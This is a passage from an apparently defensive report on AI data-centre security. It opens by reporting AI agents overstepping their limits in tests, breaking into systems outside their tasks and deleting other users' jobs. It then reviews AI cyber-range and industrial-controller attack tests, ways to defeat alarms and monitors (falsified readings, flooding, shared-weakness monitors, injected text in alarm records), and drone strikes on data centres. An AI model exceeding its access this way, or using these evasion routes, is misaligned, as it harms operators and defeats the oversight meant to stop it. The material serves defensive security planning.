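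The cases suggest that models pick up habits in training and carry them from one task to another. OpenAI's agents attacked the package server during a spreadsheet task as well as in hacking tests, and Mythos 5 overstepped in tests set up by two different organisations. It is less clear how firmly these habits are fixed. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and found that they compromised systems outside the task at less than 1% of the earlier rate. If this result holds, the behaviour depends heavily on context, but OpenAI produced the result itself, after the incident. Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself, but only after it had broken in, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

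None of this proves that a model has a lasting aim to control computers. To find out, investigators would need to study how the behaviour arose. METR has called for inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder, but its own investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question.

### Whether any agent reached the building

No published account describes an agent reaching door locks, alarms, power or cooling. The closest any agent got was the control plane of OpenAI's research cluster. That cluster ran on a managed cloud service, and a cloud provider would normally keep its building equipment on separate systems.

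The agents also had little reason to look for such equipment, because they were after flags and information about the scorer. If one had shut down the cooling, staff would very probably have noticed, so the absence of any such report is fairly good evidence that it did not happen, but much weaker evidence that the agents had no path to the equipment. METR had no remit to assess how far the intrusion went, and OpenAI does not describe checking the connections between its clusters and the buildings around them. The direct evidence on whether agents can operate industrial equipment comes from tests on simulated controls.

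## Can someone who controls the computers reach the doors, cooling and power?

In tests, AI agents have found and used routes from ordinary computers to industrial equipment, both in simulated networks and on real controllers in a laboratory. None of those tests took place in a data centre. Whether an intruder could do the same at a particular site depends on how its owner has connected the computers to the doors, cooling and power.

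Industrial equipment used to be harder to reach because it had no outside connections. *AE3GIS* (Berhanu, Squires and colleagues, 2026), a paper on industrial security training, explains that linking industrial controls to ordinary computer networks made plants more efficient and easier to monitor, but gave attackers many more ways in.

### How the networks come to be joined

Two systems can be on separate networks and still trust the same accounts. Companies usually keep staff accounts in a central directory, and the door software or the building management system may use it to decide who can log in. An intruder who takes over the directory can give any account new permissions, and the other systems will accept them. A firewall between the networks does little to prevent this, because it has to let the logins through.

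Remote maintenance creates another connection. Companies that supply chillers, batteries and cameras often maintain them over the internet, so someone who breaks into a supplier's systems may be able to reach all of its customers. In 2021, intruders broke into Verkada, a US company whose customers manage their security cameras through its online service. According to Verkada, they got in through a server that its support staff used to maintain customers' cameras. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged, in a case against the company, that the intruders gained access to live video from more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals. Customers' passwords did not protect them because the intruders came in through the supplier. Suppliers of locks and cooling equipment often have similar access to their customers' systems, although the breach does not show that the intruders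 could have opened a door.

The software behind a shared dashboard can often send commands to equipment as well as show staff what it is doing. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an example from tests of AI models that Booz Allen, a US consulting company, ran on industrial equipment in its laboratory. One supervisory server had live, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. Whoever controlled that server could send commands to all 14 devices and falsify what the operators saw on their screens.

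The management chips on servers are another route. They work independently of the operating system, so security software running on that system can't monitor them. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in widely used management-chip software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login remotely. CISA did not disclose who had exploited it or against whom.

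An attacker who controls these chips could switch off large numbers of servers at once. That alone would not give them control of the chillers or doors, but it could if the chips' management network, which engineers built for emergencies, also carried the building's controls. Operators often connect remotely switched power strips to that network, so an intruder could also control the servers' electricity supply.

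### Zones and one-way links

The usual defence is to divide the network into zones and allow only listed kinds of traffic between them. Many industrial sites follow the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels, from the physical process at the bottom, through its controllers and the supervisory computers, to the office network at the top. Damon Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that industrial operators adopted the model in the 1990s. Designers commonly put an intermediate zone between the office and the plant. Computers on both sides can exchange data with servers in that zone but can't connect directly to each other.

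An AI data centre needs at least one more boundary besides the one between office and plant, because the training cluster belongs to neither. If an owner separates the office from the cooling controls but lets the cluster's control plane communicate freely with those controls, an agent running on the cluster has a shorter route to them than an office worker does.

Firewalls are software and can be misconfigured. A one-way link, or data diode, avoids this problem because it has no hardware for a return path. Typically, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. Temperature readings can leave the plant, but nobody can send a command back through that fibre, whatever account they hold.

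A one-way link like this would suit Equinix's readings, which flow from the building to the cluster, but not Google's cloud-based cooling control, which has to send commands into the plant. An operator who wants AI outside the plant to control the cooling must therefore give up the strongest form of separation and rely on the local controllers' checks. Engineers also still need to update the controllers behind a one-way link, and if they do so through a second connection or a laptop they use elsewhere, they create a route into the plant.

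### What AI agents managed on simulated networks

AISI tests AI agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long attack. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to get through ordinary computers before it can reach the controls.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had failed to complete Cooling Tower with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show it was bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

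Weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reported. With only ten attempts, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance. But even one success shows that the model can complete the task, and reaching that point took only a later version of the same model.

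Cooling Tower is much easier to attack than a real site. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. Nobody watches for the attack, and AISI does not penalise an agent for actions that would set off security alerts. Starting with access makes less of a difference if the attacker is an AI agent that the operator already runs inside its network, but a real operator might notice any attacker's failed attempts and cut off its access.

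AISI had listed no later post about Cooling Tower by late October 2026. Two later tests have each covered half of it, one the ordinary network and the other the equipment.

AISI built Zero Energy, the harder of its ordinary networks, with the US security company SpecterOps. The network represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The designers planted no route for the attacker to find. To succeed, an agent had to gain administrative control of the research zone's Windows computers.

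Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The steps that stopped agents on Cooling Tower in April are therefore probably no longer much of an obstacle for the best models, at least when nobody is defending the network.

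A mistake in the test network's router configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers in front of them. This made the task easier and the models' result less impressive, but an operator who relies on network zones could make the same mistake. It occurred even though AISI had built the network with a specialist company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design.

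AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, but he noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so testing on it cannot show what an agent would do after reaching the edge of a plant.

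### What they managed on real controllers

Booz Allen's test of AI models, published in October 2026, began outside the plant and ended at moving machinery. Its laboratory resembled a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The network had corporate, intermediate and production zones, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Staff gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents.

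The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. A model also identified a possible route to a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault. That route is more worrying than control of the arm, because staff rely on such relays as a last resort.

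Firewalls, network divisions between zones, and security software slowed the models and blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting on the equipment itself prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around these obstacles, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, which many industrial devices carry out without checking who sent them. If a site's controllers work like this, its protection depends almost entirely on keeping intruders out of the control zone.

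A person had to approve each exploit and each physical action, so the test does not show that a model could complete such an attack unsupervised. Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary and did not name the two models it used. It also sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. An independent repeat of the test on data centre equipment would be more informative, especially if the operators had changed the default passwords.

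Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans 89.5% to 92.9% of the time, while the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, managed 36.2%. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. On a real network, those plans would have failed at the boundaries between zones.

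### Knowing what to break

An intruder who reaches the controls still has to know which change will do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a lack of this engineering knowledge has held attackers back, since sending commands to industrial controllers has been easy for years. Some would-be saboteurs clearly lack it. One piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants had a mistake that made it delete itself before doing anything, and its author never finished the part meant to change the plant's settings.

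In a case from the second quarter of 2026, an intruder knew enough about the refrigeration controls at an Israeli food producer to alter them and destroy the compressors. The intruder also changed the controller's login details, which locked the operators out. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

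This is a closer parallel to a data centre than a robotic arm is, because many data centres also use compressors for cooling. An intruder can stop a training run just by turning off the cooling. Causing lasting damage takes more expertise, and the effects can continue long after the operators have regained control.

AI models may make that expertise easier to obtain. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Dragos found that Claude had identified a system linked to the utility's equipment as a potentially critical target and looked for a route to it (WaterWorld, *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*). The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised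 the operational systems. It judged that the models had considerably sped up the use of known methods but had not invented any new industrial attack.

Attackers have also caused physical damage with no publicly known help from AI. Help Net Security reported that in the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. The equipment was therefore vulnerable to people before AI agents could attack it, and measures that protect it from people should also make it harder for an agent to attack.

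### Straining the power supply from inside the cluster

An intruder can strain power equipment without reaching the building's controls, because the computing jobs determine how much electricity the site draws. In training, all the accelerators calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. The exchange uses much less power, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls together.

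Suppose 50,000 accelerators each drop from 1,000 to 400 watts at the same moment. The site's demand falls by 30 megawatts and returns when the next calculation begins. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that fluctuations of tens of megawatts stretched the limits of the power grid. Swings this large can also occur when a large job starts, stops or saves a checkpoint.

The rhythm of these swings in power demand matters as well as their size. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warn that swings matching a critical frequency of the electricity system could physically damage grid equipment, because repeated swings at that frequency reinforce each other.

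The paper describes unintended power swings during normal training, which engineers are working to smooth out. Someone who controls the control plane can start and stop jobs, so in principle they could make the swings worse. How much worse would depend on the site's batteries, transformers and grid connection. The paper is not evidence that anyone has done this deliberately.

Choukse and colleagues compared several remedies. Software can give the chips extra work during the pauses to keep their demand steady, the chips can limit how fast their own power use changes, and energy storage near the racks can absorb the difference. The software remedy is the easiest to install, but an intruder with administrator rights on the cluster might be able to switch it off, while storage with its own local controls would keep working.

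### How quickly a rack heats up

If the cooling stops while the chips keep working, how long they take to overheat depends on how much heat they produce and how much the surrounding material can absorb. In a hypothetical example, a rack draws 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as some current racks of AI accelerators, and almost all of it becomes heat. The rack's coolant and metal can together hold as much heat as 100 kilograms of water. Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, and 130 kilowatts is 130,000 joules a second.

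- Rate of warming: 130,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186) ≈ 0.31 °C a second
- Time to warm by 20 °C: 20 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 64 seconds

The example assumes that all the heat stays in the rack and spreads evenly. Real racks lose some heat to the air, which gives slightly more time. But if the coolant around the chips stops moving, they warm faster than the average because their heat can't spread to the rest of the material. If only the chillers fail and the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes absorbs heat too. Ten times as much water would give nearly 11 minutes.

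Reducing the computing load slows the warming, just as adding water does. If the rack's power fell to 13 kilowatts at once, the rack would also take nearly 11 minutes to warm by 20 °C. The most useful response to a cooling failure is therefore to stop the chips within seconds.

An engineer on duty could hardly read an alert, check that it was genuine and reach the right rack in 64 seconds. A remote command might arrive in time, but it would travel through the network and the control plane, which an intruder may already have taken over. Protective shutdown therefore has to be local and automatic. A temperature or flow sensor at the rack or its cooling unit should be able to cut the power directly, even with the network cable unplugged, and nobody should be able to change its limits from a remote account.

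Modern accelerators already have part of this protection, because they slow down as they get hot and switch off at a set temperature. A cooling failure is therefore more likely to end in a sudden stop than in a fire. But the pumps and power supplies need limits of their own, and an intruder who can install new firmware on a server may be able to change some of its protections. The motor in Booz Allen's laboratory that could not be started remotely shows how a setting on the equipment itself can stop an attacker who already controls the network.

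A drawback of local shutdown is that a faulty sensor can stop a healthy rack, which may interrupt the whole training run. An intruder could also try to trigger the shutdown by overheating the rack, though in that case the operators would lose time but keep their equipment.

Many sites protecting themselves at the same moment can cause a larger problem. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Each site's equipment had acted locally and automatically to protect its own computers. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, and grid operators had to bring it back down. Owners of large sites therefore need to agree with grid operators in advance on when protective equipment will disconnect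 a site and how the site will reconnect.

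## Can an alarm be trusted if the intruder is already on the network?

Local shutdown can save the equipment, but it doesn't tell anyone that an intruder caused the fault. A site needs alarms for that, and many alarms reach the guards over a computer network. An intruder who can alter that network's traffic may be able to silence the alarms before anyone enters the building. Guards can then trust the alarms only if at least one complete path, from a sensor to a person who can act, is outside the intruder's control.

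### The four links of an alarm

An alarm works in four steps: a sensor detects something, a line carries the signal to a monitoring station, someone assesses whether it is genuine, and someone responds. In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Gordon and Wyss (2005) count an intruder as undetected if any of the first three steps fails. A working alarm that a security officer ignores therefore counts the same as a broken sensor.

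Engineers who protect nuclear sites combine the links into one number, the probability of interrupting an intruder:

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) defines three probabilities. P(D) is the chance that a sensor detects the intruder. P(C) is the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly and gets the message to the responders. P(R|A) is the chance that responders who have received the message arrive before the intruder finishes.

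Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard takes its response times from US rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. It gives responders five minutes for "open storage", where secret material may be left outside approved containers, and 15 minutes for "closed storage", where staff must keep it inside them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines both terms in its *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). A running training cluster can't be locked in a container, so five minutes is the closer match for a data hall.

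Suppose an intruder trips a sensor and needs ten more minutes to finish. The sensor works 90% of the time, and the message gets through 95% of the time. Real response times vary, and the software Gordon and Wyss used treats each time as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 30% of its average. If the two limits are average response times, responders arrive first in about 93% of cases at the faster site and 18% at the slower one.

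- Five-minute response: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80
- Fifteen-minute response: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.18 ≈ 0.15

Better sensors could not make up for the slower response. Even with perfect detection and communication, the slower site would interrupt only 18% of intruders.

A second sensor deeper inside the building adds little protection. It helps only when the outer sensor has missed the intruder, and by then responders have less time. If the intruder needs four more minutes, responders who take five minutes on average have only about a 30% chance of arriving in time. With the same 90% and 95% as before, the second sensor adds 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 2.6 percentage points.

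A small delay in the alarm message can determine whether responders arrive in time. *Physical Security Modeling* (Osborn, 2020) gives a timeline for an attack on a hypothetical plant. A sensor detects the attackers after 5 seconds, but the responders don't learn of it until 125 seconds. They arrive at 284 seconds, one second before the sabotage. If the message had gone out two seconds later and delayed every later step equally, they would have arrived after the sabotage.

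Guards who arrive in time may still not know what has happened inside. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, the detailed rules for the same secure rooms, require someone with the right clearance to inspect the room and look for the cause of the alarm. They have up to 60 minutes to arrive unless officials approve a different time. In a data centre, the equivalent would be an engineer who can tell whether anyone has tampered with the servers.

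### Blocking the message

If an intruder blocks every message, P(C) is zero and so is the chance of interruption, however good the sensors and guards are. Extra sensors don't help if they all report over the same network. The calculation for the second sensor assumed that its message could get through, but one intruder on a shared network can stop both messages.

Gordon and Wyss modelled an intruder who attacks the computers first and then goes through a fence, an entrance and a vault. They assumed that a successful attack on the network completely defeats every alarm and lock it controls. This was an assumption of the model and they did not test it on real equipment. They calculated the site's overall effectiveness as:

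P(E) = 1 − (1 − P(physical)) × (1 − P(network))

Here P(network) is the chance that the computer defences keep the intruder out, and P(physical) is the chance that the physical protection left after a network attack stops the intruder. If all the alarms depend on the network, P(physical) falls to zero and the site's effectiveness equals P(network). The faster site in the earlier example stops 80% of intruders who ignore the network, so if its computer defences work less than 80% of the time, an intruder would do better to attack the network first.

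In the model, the combined attack was the intruder's best choice only when the network was weak and controlled something worth disabling. Gordon and Wyss concluded that a site gains little from strengthening either its computer security or its physical security while the other stays poor. For an AI agent that already runs on the cluster, P(network) depends on how well the operator has separated the cluster from the alarms.

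### Falsifying the readings

False readings can be more dangerous than missing ones, because a missing reading gives staff a reason to investigate. *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials* (Herdes, White and colleagues, 2021) ranks the possible results of tampering with a security system from worst to least bad: a change that nobody notices, strange behaviour that the operator can see, and outright failure.

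Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known example of false readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013; relevant passage reproduced in Quotables, 2018) explains that during an attack, Stuxnet replaced the plant's current sensor readings with ones it had recorded earlier, so the control room's screens suggested normal operation. Any software that was supposed to raise an alarm automatically received the same false readings as the operators.

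The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. The evidence that Stuxnet caused it is indirect. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that up to 10% of the centrifuges at Natanz broke each year in normal use. Operators who saw normal readings and a familiar kind of breakage had little reason to suspect sabotage.

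A measurement that didn't pass through the infected controllers could have exposed the difference. In a data centre, this could be a temperature gauge on the coolant pipe that staff read in person, or a power meter that doesn't report through the building management system. Staff would need to compare the readings regularly with what their screens show.

In 2017 intruders put Triton, a later piece of malware, into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety system is a set of separate controllers meant to shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous and everything else has failed. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that some of these controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led the owner to look for the cause. FireEye believed the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident.

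The plant had a separate safety system, but the intruders could still reach it remotely, so separate equipment was not enough. The tampering came to light because the controllers were designed to stop the plant when they found a fault in themselves. If the controllers had kept running, the owner might have learned of the tampering only when the plant needed its safety system.

### Flooding the responders

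An intruder can also leave every sensor working and set off so many alarms that responders can't keep up. In the earlier example, suppose the extra alarms double the average response time from five minutes to ten. Responders then arrive in time in only half of cases, and the chance of interruption falls from 80% to 43%. Staff may also switch off an alarm that keeps sounding for no apparent reason, so the intruder doesn't have to disable it.

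Flooding works partly because guards already expect most alarms to be false. If a site's door contacts, motion sensors and software make 10,000 checks a day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the site will average 10 false alarms a day.

- False alarms a day: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- False alarms a year: 10 × 365 = 3,650

If one real intrusion sets off one alarm during the year, about one alarm in 3,650 is real. Each check is 99.9% reliable when nothing is wrong, but real intrusions are so rare that any given alarm is almost certainly false. Improving the detection of real intrusions barely changes this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, but would still leave 365 false alarms for every real one.

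ODNI's limit for secure rooms is far stricter, at one false alarm every 30 days for each separately controlled section of the alarm system. With so few false alarms, guards can treat every alarm as an intrusion until they know otherwise. A section that runs 10,000 checks a day meets this limit only if no more than one check in 300,000 raises a false alarm. That rate is much easier to achieve in a locked, empty room than in a data hall where technicians come and go, or in software that watches thousands of accounts.

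JAEA explains that a sensor raises an alarm when its signal passes a threshold. A higher threshold makes the sensor less sensitive, so it filters out more background noise but also misses more real intruders.

### Letting AI sort the alarms

Ten false alarms a day, at 20 minutes each, take up more than three hours of staff time. People who have found nothing a hundred times may check the next alarm less carefully. An obvious solution is to have an AI system rank alarms by how likely they are to be real. Smolaks noted that such systems can replace hand-written rules for ranking a data centre's alarms. In Uptime's surveys, operators trusted AI with this kind of work more than with any other.

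The sorting system becomes another part of the chain. If it wrongly dismisses 5% of real alarms, P(C) in the earlier example falls from 95% to about 90%, and the chance of interruption falls from 80% to 76%. The system could still be worthwhile if the guards, with fewer false alarms, reach the remaining alarms sooner.

The calculation is less favourable if the AI system shares a weakness with whatever it watches. If two monitors each miss one unauthorised action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss an action only once in a hundred. If they are copies of one model, or read the same falsified log, they may both miss it one time in ten, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. METR faced a version of this problem when it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack in which that model had taken part.

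An intruder may also mislead the sorting system directly, because alarm records can contain text that the intruder wrote. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to compromise AI systems that do security work. They consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

For these reasons, an AI system is safer if it can reorder alarms or add new ones but cannot close any. People should also check a random sample of the alarms it ranks lowest. A 5% sample of 3,650 alarms is about 180 a year, which is enough to reveal frequent mistakes. But the sample would have only a 5% chance of including any particular missed intrusion, so a second alarm is still needed. A simple fixed rule, such as sounding an alarm whenever a door opens while the hall should be empty, gives better protection against a shared weakness because no text can make it ignore the door.

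### Separate paths and what they cost

The most direct fix is to give the intrusion alarm its own equipment. ODNI requires the alarm to be independent of the fire, smoke and water alarms, with dedicated cables between the sensors and their control unit and 24 hours of backup power. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tells designers that security equipment may need its own electricity and fibre connections.

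This means paying for a second set of cables and for people to maintain it. Herdes and colleagues note that smaller sites with radioactive materials may lack the resources for elaborate separation, and that some treat their whole security system as one zone. A company that spends billions of dollars on a campus can afford the cables, but it may find it harder to keep them separate through years of repairs, because connecting the alarm to the main network would let staff see everything on one screen.

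Even ODNI allows an alarm system on a wider network, provided the computer that runs it is in a locked room and its traffic is encrypted and isolated from everything else. If anyone can reprogram a component remotely, the owner must also monitor the network continuously. ODNI lets only people with the right clearance change the alarm, but this works less well against an AI agent that has taken over one of their accounts.

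Herdes and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement for monitoring radioactive sources. The innermost equipment sits in a sealed enclosure with its own tamper detectors, and its network connects only to the next zone out. They suggest one-way links that send alarms out but block incoming commands, so someone has to go to the equipment to change a setting or install an update.

On a supervised line, equipment continuously checks that the connection is intact, so cutting the cable raises an alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Security system signal supervision* covers static methods, which typically look for a constant electrical value, and dynamic methods, which use a changing signal that is harder to imitate. ODNI similarly requires a failed sensor to raise an alarm that continues until someone investigates.

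Line supervision raises a warning when a message is blocked, but it also raises false alarms when the line has an ordinary fault. ODNI permits a second communication path to reduce the number of investigations into breaks shorter than five minutes. Supervision protects only the line, so an intruder who controls the computer that writes the messages can send a false all-clear over an intact, encrypted connection.

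Staff also need records that an intruder cannot rewrite. A monitored machine can send each log entry immediately to a separate server, where the machine's administrators cannot edit or delete it. The server can also store a mathematical fingerprint computed from each entry and the previous fingerprint, so that a later change shows up as a break in the sequence. An intruder can still send false entries or stop sending them, so a gap should trigger an alert. Such logs take up storage and may expose private data, and they help only if a person or program reads them in time.

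ODNI has a similar rule for the alarm panel. It bans automatic resets and requires each alarm to stay on display until an authorised person has inspected the room. It also requires a record of who switched the system on or off.

Triton made it clear that local protective trips (the automatic cut-offs at the rack or cooling unit) need protection too. One safeguard is a switch on the equipment that someone must turn by hand before anyone can change the trip's program. Engineers then have to walk to the equipment for every update and remember to turn the switch back.

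Of the remedies, human patrols depend least on the network, but they are slow. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a US defence checklist, describes an alarm as often better than random checks every four hours because it detects an intrusion immediately. A guard who visits a room once every four hours has about a 4% chance (10 ÷ 240) of arriving during an intruder's ten-minute stay.

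A patrol is more useful for finding what an intruder left behind, such as a forced door, an unfamiliar device or a hot rack that looks normal on the screens, but it won't reveal a changed permission. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before covering holidays and sickness. ODNI uses people mainly as a substitute when the alarm fails. Someone with clearance must then stay in the room, or guards must watch its perimeter continuously, until the system works again.

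Guards also need radios and keys that work without the network. ODNI does not accept badge readers and similar access controls as the way to secure an empty room, so hacking the badge system should not be enough to open one.

### Alerts about AI agents

A software alert about an AI agent has the same four links. The sensor is a program that checks the agent's actions or network traffic, and the alert has to reach someone who understands it. That person must be able to pause the job or cut its connections, which a guard at the door usually can't do.

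This chain failed at different points in the incidents at AI developers. Anthropic had no sensor on the agents that deleted other people's jobs. OpenAI's alert in June 2026 reached the on-call staff, but they saw no need to stop the test. More sensors would not have fixed this failure of assessment. The chain worked better with ROME, because the firewall that raised the alarm was outside the agent's job.

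The interruption formula also shows how fast the response must be. One model needed 16 minutes to reach Booz Allen's control zone and act there, and AISI stopped its agents within an hour. If an attack took 16 minutes on average and the response took an hour, with the same spread as before, staff would arrive in time in only about 1% of cases. With a five-minute response, they would succeed in about 99%.

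These times come from unrelated tests, and AISI's hour was an upper limit, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, people seem able to respond fast enough if someone on duty understands the alert and is allowed to act on it without asking a manager. A faster agent, or one that starts closer to its target, would leave time only for an automatic response.

False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, because each one stops legitimate work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Anthropic's screening software would have blocked about a million harmless actions in August 2026. The actual rate was at most about 0.002%, even if every block was a mistake. Blocking one action disrupts little work, and pausing one job disrupts somewhat more. Halting a whole training run over a single alert is harder to justify, even with a recent checkpoint.

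The authority to stop an agent should be separate from the authority to switch off its monitor. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve the most sensitive commands, but the NIST text they build on warns that this can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. A single on-call engineer should therefore be able to pause an agent, while disabling the monitor should require approval from two people. Neither approval should come from an account that an agent can use.

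Operators can test all of this with a drill. Someone stages a harmless violation without warning the on-call staff and measures how long they take to stop it. The team then repeats the drill with the alerts' usual network path disconnected. If nobody responds the second time, the site has no independent alarm.

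## What have attacks on data centres shown about large, fixed sites?

In 2026, drones and missiles damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Alarms do little against such attacks, because the attacker never has to enter the building. Most of these sites ran ordinary cloud services, which rent computing and storage to many customers, though two of the Russian sites also trained AI models. The attacks are the best evidence so far of how a large computing site fails under serious physical damage and how long it takes to recover.

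### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers can keep copies of their work in two zones, so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop their service. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

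Amazon said that Iranian strikes on its facilities damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to put out the fires caused further damage in some cases, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE were "significantly impaired".

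Amazon first wrote that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site, and it did not confirm the drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after first reporting a disruption, as The Stack noted. An AI developer that rents data-centre space may have to decide whether to move its work before it knows what has happened at the site.

Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline, but most customers there had already left, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

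In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Separate zones protect customers well against unrelated accidents, but they are close enough together for one war to damage several of them. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* reported that most customers in the UAE resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon did not say how many customers that was, so the size of the loss is unclear.

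Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, but it could not rebuild its damaged sites in the UAE and Bahrain within six months of the strikes. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE at that point, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The continuing conflict probably slowed the work.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

By October, data centres had become regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed the data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine then attacked the Russian internet company Yandex, which runs a search engine, a cloud service and one of the country's leading AI models. Drones struck its data centres in the regions of Ryazan on 8 October, Kaluga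 on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. These were three of the company's six data centres, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. Two of the three shut down completely.

The site in the Ryazan region shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian arms industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* pointed out that the plant could have been the target. Two more strikes on Yandex within three days make that less likely, but a data centre can clearly be at risk from attacks aimed at its neighbours.

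The third strike disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Banking apps and shops that depended on Yandex also stopped working. The attack also damaged local electrical substations and cut power in parts of the city, so even an undamaged data hall could have lost power.

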